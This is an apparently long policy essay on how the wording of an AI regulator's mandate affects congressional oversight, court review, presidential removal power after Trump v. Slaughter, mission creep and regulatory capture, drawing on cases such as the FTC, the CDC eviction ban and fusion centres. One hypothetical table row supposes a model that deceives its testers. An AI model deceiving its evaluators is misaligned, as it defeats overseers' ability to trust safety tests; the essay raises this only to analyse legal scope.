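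All this depends on people knowing that an agency has harmed them. Suppose an AI regulator makes 20 mistakes, blocking ten harmless models and clearing ten dangerous ones. All ten blocked developers complain, but only one of the dangerous models does visible harm in its first few years. Legislators hear about 11 mistakes, ten of which were too strict, and may tell the regulator to be less strict, even though half of its mistakes were too lenient. When the danger is a rare disaster, the public may not complain until the disaster has happened.

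Legislators also have to decide whom to believe. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) rejects the assumptions that delegation amounts to abdication and that oversight always prevents it. In its model, legislators can learn from a complaint if the complainant shares their aims or would be penalized for lying. A developer who complains that a test was pointless may meet neither condition. Even a true complaint achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators sometimes have to step in before these safeguards work, and that scholars know much less about when they choose to.

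Inspection by legislators would fill part of the gap. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) concludes that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. But committees choose their subjects partly for political reasons. According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), they can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, often after a complaint or a failure. That helps explain why Congress almost stopped holding hearings on offshore drilling when the safety record looked good.

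A detailed mandate should help inspectors most, because it specifies what they should look for. In August 2026 five Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration about its voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. They wanted answers about its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatened national security (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If Congress had written the standards into law, the senators could have asked straight away whether officials had applied them.

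So vague wording leaves legislators more dependent on complaints, and the people most at risk from frontier AI are unlikely to complain. This is a reason to prefer a detailed mandate for an AI regulator, even if a vague one works well for regulating, say, airline fares, where passengers know what they paid.

### How much discretion laws grant

Two large studies have measured how much freedom legislators leave to agencies. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined 257 major laws that Congress passed between the late 1940s and the early 1990s. For each law, they calculated r, the share of its main provisions that gave the executive branch some authority. They also calculated c, the share of 14 kinds of constraint that the law contained, such as deadlines, spending limits, reporting duties and rights of appeal. Their measure of discretion was r(1 − c).

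If half of a law's provisions delegate authority and the law contains seven of the 14 constraints, its discretion score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Removing all the constraints would double the score to 0.5.

Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress granted less discretion when the president belonged to the other party, and more on subjects where it needed more expertise. Both results fit the simple model of delegation. When Congress distrusted the president, it also tended to give authority to bodies the president had less control over, such as independent commissions.

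John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) used the length of laws to estimate how detailed they were. It compared laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, across US states, and labour laws across 19 parliamentary democracies, adjusting for differences in how many words each language needs. State laws tended to be longer when the legislature and governor were at odds and legislators had the resources to write detailed laws. In the parliamentary countries, laws were longer under coalition and minority governments, whose members have more reason to distrust the minister in charge, and shorter where cabinets changed often.

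These studies are good evidence that legislators believe detail restrains officials, since legislators write more of it when they expect disagreement. Neither study examined whether the agencies later obeyed, so they are much weaker evidence that detail works.

Legislators write detailed laws for agencies they already distrust, so comparing these agencies with those under vague laws could mislead in the same way as Carrigan's comparison of agencies with different duties.

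The measures also leave out much of what makes a mandate vague. Epstein and O'Halloran's score counts "adequate protection" as one provision, though that provision may matter more than all the others together. A law may also be long because it grants many powers. A legislature could devote 200 pages to an AI regulator's hiring, reports and appeals without defining "unsafe model".

### An agency with a hundred overseers

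A wide scope may spread an agency's oversight across so many committees that none has much control. The usual example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from 22 agencies after the September 11 attacks. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission urged Congress to give one committee in each chamber responsibility for homeland security. But *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) cites a 2010 count of 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing the department. The commission's two leaders later called the result unsatisfactory.

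Theorists disagree about whether oversight by several committees weakens Congress. Several committees may notice more problems than one, and each can hold a hearing or cut the agency's budget on its own. But committees that disagree give an agency conflicting orders, and a president can act alone while they negotiate. Each committee may also leave the tedious work to the others.

Clinton and colleagues tested this with a survey of federal managers in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush was president. About a third of the 6,690 managers they approached replied, from 128 agencies. The managers estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, in ranges such as "1–2" and "3–4", and rated how much influence Congress's committees and the White House each had over its policy. The difference between the two ratings ran from −4, total domination by the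 committees, to 4, total domination by the White House.

In agencies with more committees, the White House had more influence relative to Congress. Each step up in the range of committees, such as from one or two to three or four, was associated with a 0.22-point shift in the White House's favour, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between having no committees and having nine or more was similar to Congress dropping from "a good bit" of influence to "some" while the White House stayed at "a good bit". Among managers in the same agency, the association was about a third as strong.

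Clinton and colleagues found little sign that the White House's influence came first and committees responded to it, since managers who reported growing White House involvement did not report more committees. But the figures are managers' impressions from one period of divided government. They also compare Congress's influence with the president's, so they can't show whether either had firm control of the agency.

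The study gives less support to the idea that wide scope causes oversight to be scattered among committees. The number of policy areas an agency worked in had a correlation of only 0.17 with its number of committees, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation. Agencies with more policy areas also did not lean clearly towards the White House once Clinton and colleagues controlled for the number of committees. Even a narrow agency has at least four committees, one in each chamber to write its laws and another in each to approve its budget. Beyond that, the number depends largely on how Congress divides its own work. In the 1990s a joint committee had to do three separate analyses to work out which committees oversaw what.

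Scattered oversight can also make it harder for an industry to win politicians over. Until the 1970s a few senior committee chairs dominated Congress, and *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* (Mahoney, 2025) argues that this made lasting bargains with industries possible. Airlines and railways, for example, supported politicians in return for rules that kept out competitors. Reforms in the 1970s weakened the chairs and multiplied the subcommittees, which made the bargains harder to keep. Mahoney acknowledges other explanations for the end of those rules, including new technology and economists' criticism. If he is partly right, a single powerful AI committee would control an agency better, but developers would have only one group of politicians to win over.

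### Adding a committee for AI

The Senate is now arguing over how to organise its oversight of AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján called in September 2026 for a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject. Senator Ruben Gallego wants one too, and his office's list of subjects includes national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy.

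After the Democrats won the Senate in November, the question became part of their leadership contest. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to suggest a select committee that could "complement" the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a different plan, which combined a bipartisan joint committee of members from both chambers with a stronger role for existing committees (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). He lost to Schumer (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026).

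Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both proposed adding a committee and keeping the existing ones. Clinton and colleagues' figures suggest this would slightly weaken Congress relative to the president, unless the new committee took over work from existing ones or coordinated them. A joint committee might coordinate better, because members of the two chambers would settle some of their differences before approaching an agency. A select committee with its own technical staff might make up for the extra overlap by asking better questions.

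The other committees are unlikely to give up the subject. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the technology investigations that lawmakers plan for 2027 under ten headings, including AI companies, chips, data centres and surveillance. A short list of hazards in an AI agency's mandate would not stop most of these committees from taking an interest in the agency, but it would at least give them the same questions to ask.

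### What judges now ask

Courts can control an agency in two ways that depend on its mandate. They can strike down the mandate because Congress has delegated too much power to the agency, or rule that a particular agency decision goes beyond the mandate.

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a law that delegates authority to an agency must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has used this test to strike down laws only twice, both times in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a law under which the Federal Communications Commission makes telephone companies pay into a fund for services in poor and rural areas. Congress had set no maximum for the payments, but the Court held by six votes to three that the law gave enough guidance because it limited them to what was "sufficient" for the purpose and described the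 services the fund should support.

To pass the test, Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The Court expects more guidance when the power is greater, so a vague mandate to regulate every use of AI would be more likely to be struck down than one to set safety tests for a few developers. Even so, a vague mandate would probably survive, though three justices who dissented in 2025 would have enforced a stricter limit.

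Courts are more likely to reject an agency's reading of a vague mandate when the agency uses it for something large. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency used its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to set limits on power stations' emissions that, in practice, required companies to move from coal to gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that a decision of such economic and political significance needed clear authorisation from Congress. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine. The Court was also suspicious because the agency had found the power in a little-used section of an old law, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes.

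Judges have also taken back the job of interpreting unclear laws. For 40 years they accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to find the best reading themselves. Judges may consider the agency's view but need not accept it.

Under *Loper Bright*, some vague words give agencies more discretion than others. If a law covers "advanced AI models" without defining them, judges will decide what the phrase means. But if Congress tells an agency to take "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures, the Court accepts that Congress may have meant to let the agency choose them. If so, judges check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

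Together, the rulings suggest that detail in a mandate moves some control from judges to legislators. Judges enforcing a detailed mandate mostly apply choices that Congress has made, whereas a vague one leaves them to decide which questions are "major" and what the words best mean. Detail can also protect an agency, because a company will find it hard to argue that Congress never authorised a power that the law describes.

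### Who can dismiss the regulator

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the most important ruling of 2026 for new agencies, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 29 June that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to protect the heads of independent commissions. Similar protections at dozens of agencies now look unlikely to survive.

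The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for companies, judges cases against them or sues them. An AI regulator that could restrict a model would almost certainly be using executive power. The Court did not define the limits of that power, so it is less clear whether the president must be able to dismiss the leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results.

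In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt.

Before this ruling, a legislator who distrusted the president could write a vague mandate and give it to an independent commission. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress tended to do this. In Clinton and colleagues' survey, managers at independent commissions rated the White House's relative influence 0.78 points lower than managers at otherwise similar agencies did, more than three times the effect of moving up one range of committees. If protection from dismissal was the main reason, much of this difference should now disappear, and vague mandates will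 leave decisions to the president of the day.

The Congressional Research Service lists some tools that Congress still has, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If the minority party holds some of the seats, a president could not then push a decision through alone. These rules make an agency slower, and perhaps unable to act at all. That could be a serious problem for AI, because a president who opposed restrictions could block them by leaving seats empty. Justice Neil Gorsuch also noted that Congress may find it hard to take back authority it has granted, since a president would probably veto the attempt. This makes the original wording of a mandate more important.

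### Restricting a model under two mandates

Suppose a new AI agency orders a developer not to release a model, and the developer sues. Under a vague mandate, the agency may take "appropriate measures to protect the public from serious harm by AI models". Under a detailed mandate, it must test models before release and may restrict those that give substantial help with making biological weapons or breaking into computers.

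| The agency's reason | Vague mandate | Listed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that the model helps people make a pathogen | Probably lawful, though the developer can argue that Congress never clearly allowed a ban | Lawful if the tests support the finding |
| The model deceives its testers about something unrelated to biology or hacking | Uncertain | Unlawful |
| The model could put many people out of work | Probably unlawful without clearer words | Unlawful |

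The agency would have a better chance in court under the vague mandate than the Environmental Protection Agency had in 2022, because Congress would have written the law recently and with AI models in mind. A judge might still doubt that "appropriate measures" include keeping a product worth billions of dollars off the market. Congress could remove most of that doubt by adding that the agency may forbid a release. Specifying the agency's powers while leaving the hazards vague might suit legislators who worry about unforeseen hazards but want the agency to win in court.

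The listed mandate makes the pathogen case simpler because the two sides would argue about the tests, and a committee could ask about the same tests at a hearing. But the agency would lose the deception case unless the deception had made those tests unreliable.

If the agency lets a dangerous model through, the developer has no reason to sue, and courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to act. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), judges can order an agency to take a specific step only if the law requires it. They could therefore order the tests that the detailed mandate requires, but nothing as definite under the vague one. Somebody would still have to bring the case, and a person who merely fears a future pathogen would struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require.

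Even if the tests took place, the listed mandate only provides that the agency *may* restrict a model that fails them. After *Slaughter*, a president who wanted the model released could replace the agency's head with someone who would allow it. A law providing that the agency *must* restrict such a model would be harder to evade. The choice between "may" and "must" could therefore matter more than the number of hazards listed, although a mandatory restriction would also apply when a test was badly designed.

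### A test that *Slaughter* makes possible

To learn whether detailed mandates restrain agencies, researchers need a change in political pressure that legislators did not plan for when they wrote the mandates. *Slaughter* comes close to such a change because it gave the president more power over dozens of agencies at once without changing the wording of their laws. Researchers could score those laws by how much discretion they give each agency, then measure how far each agency's rules and enforcement moved towards the president's preferences. If detailed mandates do restrain agencies, those with detailed mandates should have moved less than those with vague ones.

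The comparison would have to start before June 2026, because President Trump had dismissed dozens of protected officials by then. Researchers would also need to allow for the possibility that a president puts less effort into agencies whose laws leave little to decide.

To test whether a detailed mandate gives courts more control, researchers would have to count the rules and orders that officials drafted and then dropped, as well as court victories, because an agency that expects to lose may never issue the order. To study committees, they could repeat Clinton and colleagues' survey before and after the Senate reorganises its work on AI, using agencies whose committees had not changed as a comparison.

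## Do vague mandates spread further than listed ones?

Vague mandates do not always spread further than listed ones. US agencies have left some vague powers almost unused for decades, and some bodies created for a single purpose have taken on much wider work without any change in the law. Supporters of narrow mandates expect vague ones to spread further because officials can take on new work by reading the same words more broadly, without having to persuade the legislature to lengthen a list. It is also harder for legislators or judges to say that an agency has outgrown its mandate when the limits are unclear.

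### Why agencies take on new work

Gersen found only mixed evidence that ambitious officials build empires, although they usually get the blame when an agency's work expands. Politicians also give agencies extra work, as Congress did with the Internal Revenue Service and as governments have done with their AI testing institutes. When no agency is responsible for a new problem, people sometimes turn to whichever one has money, staff or a power that might apply, as they turned to central banks in the crises that Tirole discusses. An organisation may also need a new purpose because it has nearly achieved its old one. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began raising money to fight polio in 1938 and turned to birth defects in 1958, three years after a successful vaccine appeared.

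Liu (2025) argues in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* that these organizations' staff move into a new subject only when it helps them stay relevant to their most powerful member states. This could also explain why many agencies refuse work. When the Environmental Protection Agency denied that it had power over greenhouse gases, the president did not want to regulate them, so claiming the power would not have pleased those in charge.

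Officials can have these motives however their mandate is worded. With a vague mandate, they can start the work and wait for someone to object, whereas with a list they usually have to ask first. Vague mandates should therefore lead to more growth that nobody approved, but not necessarily to more growth in total, because a legislature may add to a list every few years.

### The power to ban "unfair" practices

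Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. According to Beales (2003), who directed the commission's consumer protection bureau, the commission spent the next 26 years calling practices "unfair and deceptive" without distinguishing the two. In a 1964 rule on cigarettes, it set out a separate test for unfairness, based on whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The commission hardly used the test until 1972, when the Supreme Court mentioned it with apparent approval.

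The commission took this as encouragement and began to treat each part of the test as enough by itself, so it could try to ban a practice for offending public policy without showing that the practice had hurt anyone. One proposal would have made advertisers of non-prescription medicines use only the terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. Beales complains that nobody had considered whether other truthful wording would be harmful.

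In April 1978 the commission proposed rules on television advertising to children. One option was to ban advertisements aimed at children too young to understand that they were being sold something. The chairman, Michael Pertschuk, also suggested that the commission could use its unfairness power against polluters, tax cheats and employers of illegal immigrants. The Washington Post called the commission the "National Nanny".

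Congress held hostile hearings in 1979. It later withheld the commission's funding, which closed the agency for several days, and in 1980 it barred the commission from basing new advertising rules on unfairness. The commission dropped its proposal on children's advertising, and the law firm Collier Shannon Scott describes Congress's ban on reviving it as "a rare rebuke for a regulatory agency". In December 1980 the commissioners unanimously adopted a narrower test of unfairness based on injury to consumers. Congress wrote that test into the statute in 1994, and added that an offence against public policy was not enough by itself to make a practice unfair.

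Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, concluded that the commission had been following its overseers all along, although it may look as if it used a vague word to escape them until they caught up. They had set out much of the evidence a year earlier in a magazine article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, members of the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee held hearings on subjects that the commission later investigated. Congress confirmed in 1975 that the commission could make general rules, when work on many of the controversial ones had already begun. As late as 1977, members of Congress were complaining that the commission worked too slowly. Pertschuk had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee and had written much of the legislation that the commission enforced.

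Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977, after the 1976 election, had served on it the year before. To measure senators' views, Weingast and Moran used ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, which predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on the commission. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. On this account, the senators overseeing the commission had changed what they wanted, and the commission had too many cases in progress to adjust as quickly, but it had not escaped Congress's control.

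Weingast and Moran also compared the subcommittee's ratings with the commission's choice of cases between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. This fits the idea that senators steered the commission, but the consumer movement could have influenced both. The figures also stop before the commission made its proposal on children's advertising, more than a year after the subcommittee had changed, so they help explain the commission's general growth better than the proposal that made it notorious.

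The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* agrees that some of those who led the backlash in Congress, the press and the legal profession had earlier encouraged the commission. Herrine (2021), in *The Folklore of Unfairness*, disputes the standard story that the commission brought the backlash on itself, and gives more weight to organised business opposition.

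The narrower definition of "unfair" did not settle the limits of the commission's work, because Congress left "deceptive" vague and officials could still choose how often to use their unfairness power. Beales says that after 1994 the commission was so wary of using that power that it sometimes stretched the meaning of "deceptive" instead. In the late 1990s it returned to unfairness to stop companies adding unauthorised charges to telephone bills. Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* describes a more recent shift at federal consumer agencies towards rules for whole sectors and cases against market leaders.

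### The power to stop diseases spreading

The law behind the US eviction ban of 2020 combines a vague power with a list. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 lets federal health officials make whatever regulations they judge necessary to stop diseases spreading between states. Its next sentence lists measures such as inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with a catch-all, "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". Officials used the power rarely, and mostly to impose quarantines or ban the sale of animals that carry disease. In 1975, for example, they banned the sale of small turtles, which can carry salmonella.

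In March 2020 Congress suspended evictions from federally supported homes for 120 days, then let the suspension lapse. President Trump asked health officials to consider a ban of their own. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned evictions from rented homes nationwide, reasoning that evicted tenants might carry COVID-19 to another state. Congress extended the order by a month, to the end of January 2021, and the CDC then extended it three times on its own.

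In June 2021 the Supreme Court declined to stop the CDC's eviction ban. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but that he voted to let the ban stand because it had only a few weeks left. It expired on 31 July. Three days later the CDC issued a new one for counties with high transmission, which soon included more than 90% of all counties. Larkin's *The Sturm und Drang of the CDC's Home Eviction Moratorium* treats the new order as President Biden's decision.

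The Court ended the ban on 26 August, by six votes to three, in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs* (2021). It let a lower court's judgment take effect because the landlords were "virtually certain" to win, but it did not make a final ruling on the statute.

The majority thought the list showed what kinds of measures Congress had in mind, namely those that act on the disease directly by finding, isolating or destroying it. A ban on evictions is less direct, because an eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant moves to another state while infected. The majority also wanted clear words from Congress for such a large step, as the Court did in the power-station case a year later. It asked whether the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries for the sick, or free computers for people working from home, if officials only had to judge a measure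 "necessary".

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the dissenters, thought the list added to the general power or emphasised parts of it. A key drafter of the 1944 law had told Congress that the list was meant to expressly authorise inspections and similar steps. Health officials had also stopped evictions before. During an influenza outbreak in 1920, New York's health department told landlords not to remove sick tenants without its permission.

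The catch-all clause in section 361 looked almost unlimited, but the majority read it in light of the examples before it. Legislators who list examples but don't want them to narrow an agency's general power should therefore say so. But the wording alone did not restrain the CDC, whose bans lasted almost a year, interrupted only by the three-day gap.

### Terrorism centres that turned to other crimes

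Fusion centres are offices where US state and local police share intelligence with each other and with federal agencies. States founded many of the early ones after the attacks of September 2001 to help prevent terrorism. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* reported that fewer than 15% of the centres interviewed still described terrorism as their only mission. A little over 40% dealt with all crimes, and a similar share also dealt with "all hazards", which at some centres included natural disasters.

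Officials gave several reasons for the change. Some thought the whole country was moving to a wider model and wanted to keep up. Others could not interest local police in a centre that dealt only with terrorism, because most forces worried more about gangs, drugs and street crime. Officials at one centre said a wider purpose let them apply for more grants. The change was official at some centres, but at others the daily work changed while the documents stayed the same, which is close to a pure case of mission creep.

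These centres show that a body can expand beyond a narrow purpose, but they are a poor test of a listed mandate because most had no legal charter of their own. They had usually grown out of police intelligence units and relied on the laws that governed the state police. Only one had a state law that defined its responsibilities. Another was planned before the 2001 attacks as a drug-intelligence centre, but the plan lacked the political support to get funding. After the attacks, officials revised the plan and it became the state's fusion centre, so terrorism was added to its original focus on drugs.

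In 2012 a Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the Department of Homeland Security's work with the centres. Its staff read 13 months of draft intelligence reports from the department's officials at the centres. Most of the reports had nothing to do with terrorism, and the investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department had decided not to publish nearly a third of the drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. The department also could not say how much federal money it had given the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

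The investigation did not settle the argument even within the Senate. Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that the subcommittee's parent committee soon denounced the report and praised the centres for playing a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The change of purpose makes such disputes harder to resolve, because a useful report on drug smuggling is a success if the centre exists to fight crime but a distraction if it exists to prevent terrorism.

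### Who wanted the growth and who stopped it

| | Who pushed for it | Who approved it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness rules, 1970s | Senators on the subcommittee, and the commission's leaders | Congress confirmed the power to make rules, but not each rule | Congress, in 1980 |
| Eviction bans, 2020–21 | Two presidents and health officials | Congress, for one month | The Supreme Court |
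| Fusion centres' wider work | Police and state officials, partly to win grants | In some cases, only the people running the centre | Neither Congress nor the courts |

Vague wording had made the first two expansions possible for decades, but little happened until politicians wanted the growth. Political support makes mission creep harder to identify, because people disagree about whose approval counts. A subcommittee's encouragement is not a law, and Weingast and Moran warn that such committees may not represent Congress as a whole. In the eviction case, Breyer took the one-month extension as a sign that Congress accepted the CDC's view of its powers, but the majority emphasised that Congress had not acted when the final deadline approached.

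The expansions that ended also had well-organised opponents. Advertisers and landlords stood to lose money and had the means to lobby or sue. Nobody lost money when a fusion centre began to look into burglaries. Likewise, developers would have no reason to complain if an AI regulator expanded into advising them on selling their models abroad.

### Counting growth across many organisations

Three chosen cases cannot show how often vague mandates spread. These became well known because somebody sued, held hearings or published a critical report. Suppose 50 agencies have vague mandates, 50 have lists, and ten in each group take on new work. Eight of the ten with vague mandates end up in court because nobody is sure the new work is lawful. Of the ten with lists, seven get a quiet amendment and three end up in court. Someone who counted only court cases would think that vague mandates spread far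 more often, although the rate is 20% in both groups.

Researchers do not seem to have measured whether vague mandates spread further than listed ones at national regulators. The closest equivalent is a study of international organisations. *Patterns of international organization* (Lenz, Bezuijen and colleagues, 2014) uses data on 72 of them from 1950 to 2010 to compare two types. Task-specific organisations deal with a particular problem, while general-purpose ones have open-ended founding agreements that let them take up any problem their members share.

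Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *Online appendix to "A Theory of International Organization"*, conclude that an organisation's founding agreement affected how much it widened the range of subjects it dealt with. Organisations with open-ended agreements tended to widen their range more. There is also some evidence that general-purpose organisations were more likely to expand their work in the first months of COVID-19, though the capacity of their staff mattered too.

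This is the best evidence that vague mandates spread further, but it only partly applies to regulators. In Hooghe and colleagues' account, countries that have a lot in common are more willing to sign an open-ended agreement and, for other reasons, to add subjects later. Some of the growth would therefore have happened under a stricter agreement. Member states also generally have to approve a new subject, so much of this growth is not mission creep.

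A convincing study of national agencies would start with every agency that a legislature founded in a given period and score how vaguely each mandate is worded. Researchers would list each agency's activities every few years, using its rules and budgets. For each new activity, they would record whether the decision came from the legislature, from the president or a minister, or from the agency itself. They would also count the tasks that agencies refused. If vague wording encourages mission creep, agencies with vague mandates should add more activities without the legislature's approval than agencies with listed mandates, even if both groups grow by the same amount in total.

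Legislators tend to choose vague words for subjects that they expect to change, so researchers would also need to compare bodies that do the same work under different wording. Fusion centres are promising for this because many faced similar pressure from local police and could apply for the same federal grants, while their founding documents ranged from a state law to informal agreements between police forces. If the centres whose documents named only terrorism turned to other crimes as quickly as the rest, the narrow wording probably made little difference. Researchers would have to use the original documents, because some centres may have rewritten theirs to match the work they already did.

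## Are agencies that watch one industry captured more easily?

Many of the agencies that critics most often call captured watched a single industry, but researchers have not shown that narrow scope made them easier to capture. The agencies in the best-known cases could also set prices and keep out new companies, powers that an established industry can use to its own advantage. Agencies that regulate safety in a single industry have a more mixed record, and some theories imply that a broad agency could be easier to capture than a narrow one.

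### Why an industry might win over its regulator

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle for regulatory agencies. According to *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978), Bernstein thought that a young agency regulates its industry vigorously because a reform movement has just fought for it. As the movement fades, the industry becomes the only group still paying attention, and the agency gives in to it. If Bernstein was right, a new single-industry agency could be tough for years. The number of industries it oversees would matter only after the reformers had left, when an agency with several industries might still hear some disagreement.

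The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them from the start. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians sell for votes, money and campaign help. In his account, companies want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products and, above all, barriers to new competitors. They prefer these barriers to subsidies because new competitors would claim a share of the subsidies.

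Companies organise more easily than consumers, so an agency that deals with a single, well-organised industry should be the easiest to capture. But Sam Peltzman, who put Stigler's theory into mathematical form, showed that a regulator seeking political support would give something to every group that could provide it. Adding a second industry to the agency's mandate might only change which companies it favours.

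Other theories do not assume that officials are selfish. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook and sincerely believe its agenda serves the public. They also describe Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries, where even a selfless official has to get specialist information from the companies. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, likewise argues that officials who want to protect the public may still adopt an industry's policies because the industry supplies most of their information.

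These theories suggest that scope matters less than who has the expertise. The staff of a broad agency may know only a little about each industry and have to ask its companies how it works. Specialists in a single-industry agency can ask better questions, but they may spend their whole careers among the same people.

### Railways and airlines

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, is the traditional example of a captured agency. Stigler thought criticising it for helping the railways made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. But his figures on railways came from state laws of the 1930s. States where railways carried freight over short distances, and so competed most with trucks, set stricter weight limits for trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese report another possible explanation. States with long railway hauls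 may have had fewer people, which would have made heavy trucks less dangerous there.

Evidence from the 1930s also can't show whom the commission served when it was new. Weingast discusses a study of its first years by Robert Spann and Edward Erickson, who found that rates for short journeys fell and rates for long ones rose. They calculated that the country lost overall, and concluded that Congress had not created the commission for the public. Weingast replies that the farmers who had campaigned for it probably gained from cheaper short journeys, so the law could have served them despite the national loss. The commission's record therefore fits Bernstein's account of an ageing agency at least as well as Stigler's theory.

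In 1935, Congress added interstate trucking to the work of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railroads. The commission restricted entry into trucking as well, and for decades both industries had some protection from new competitors. This counts against Macey's argument that an agency is harder to capture when it regulates rival industries.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes from 1938, also seems to have changed with age. Economists found that its fares were higher than those on similar flights within California, which the board did not regulate. But Weingast points out that in one of these studies, by William Jordan, the gap was negligible in the late 1940s and appeared only about a decade later. In the 1970s the board began to allow more competition, and in 1978 Congress passed a law to phase out its control of fares and routes.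 Bernstein's theory does not account for this late recovery, and the original version of Stigler's theory does not easily explain why an industry would lose regulation that protected it.

Both agencies favoured their industries for long periods, but both also controlled prices and entry, the powers that Stigler thought companies wanted most. To separate the effect of scope from that of those powers, researchers would need to compare them with broad agencies that had the same powers.

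### Weingast's budget test

Weingast thought Bernstein's and Stigler's theories were both too rigid. In his "political cycles" model, an agency serves whichever groups currently give politicians support on the issues it handles. It drifts towards the industry when a public movement fades, but a new movement can bring it back.

He tested the three theories by looking at what Congress paid agencies to do. Courts required agencies to base their decisions on substantial evidence. Companies submitted plenty of it, while the unorganised public submitted almost none. An agency that wanted to decide against an industry therefore had to do its own research, and Congress could make that difficult by withholding funds for it.

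| Theory | Who benefits | Expected funding for the agency's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler's acquired regulation | The industry, from the start | Grows more slowly than the rest of the budget |
| Bernstein's ageing agency | The public at first, then the industry | Generous at first, then declining |
| Weingast's political cycles | Whichever groups are active | Grows faster when Congress wants to help unorganised groups |

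Weingast applied the test to the regulators of consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. He concluded that his model fitted best for all of them except food and drugs. Recent changes there seemed to have hurt both companies and the public, and none of the theories fitted.

Nuclear power is the most relevant case for single-industry agencies. As environmental groups began to contest new plants, the average time to process a construction permit application rose from 10.5 months for those filed in 1966 to 37.7 months for those filed in 1970. In 1971 a court also required environmental reviews of new plants. Congress could have exempted applications already under way, but did not. It did increase funding for licensing by an average of 45% a year, more than the 32% the regulator had requested, and limited the growth of work on safety standards to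 41%, less than the requested 57%. These changes favoured the industry, but Weingast judged them too small to reverse the trend.

One single-industry regulator became less helpful to its industry once opponents organised. The Federal Trade Commission has a wide scope, yet it spent years protecting small businesses from competition before Congress revived its work for consumers. Both cases are evidence against the idea that an agency's scope decides whom it serves.

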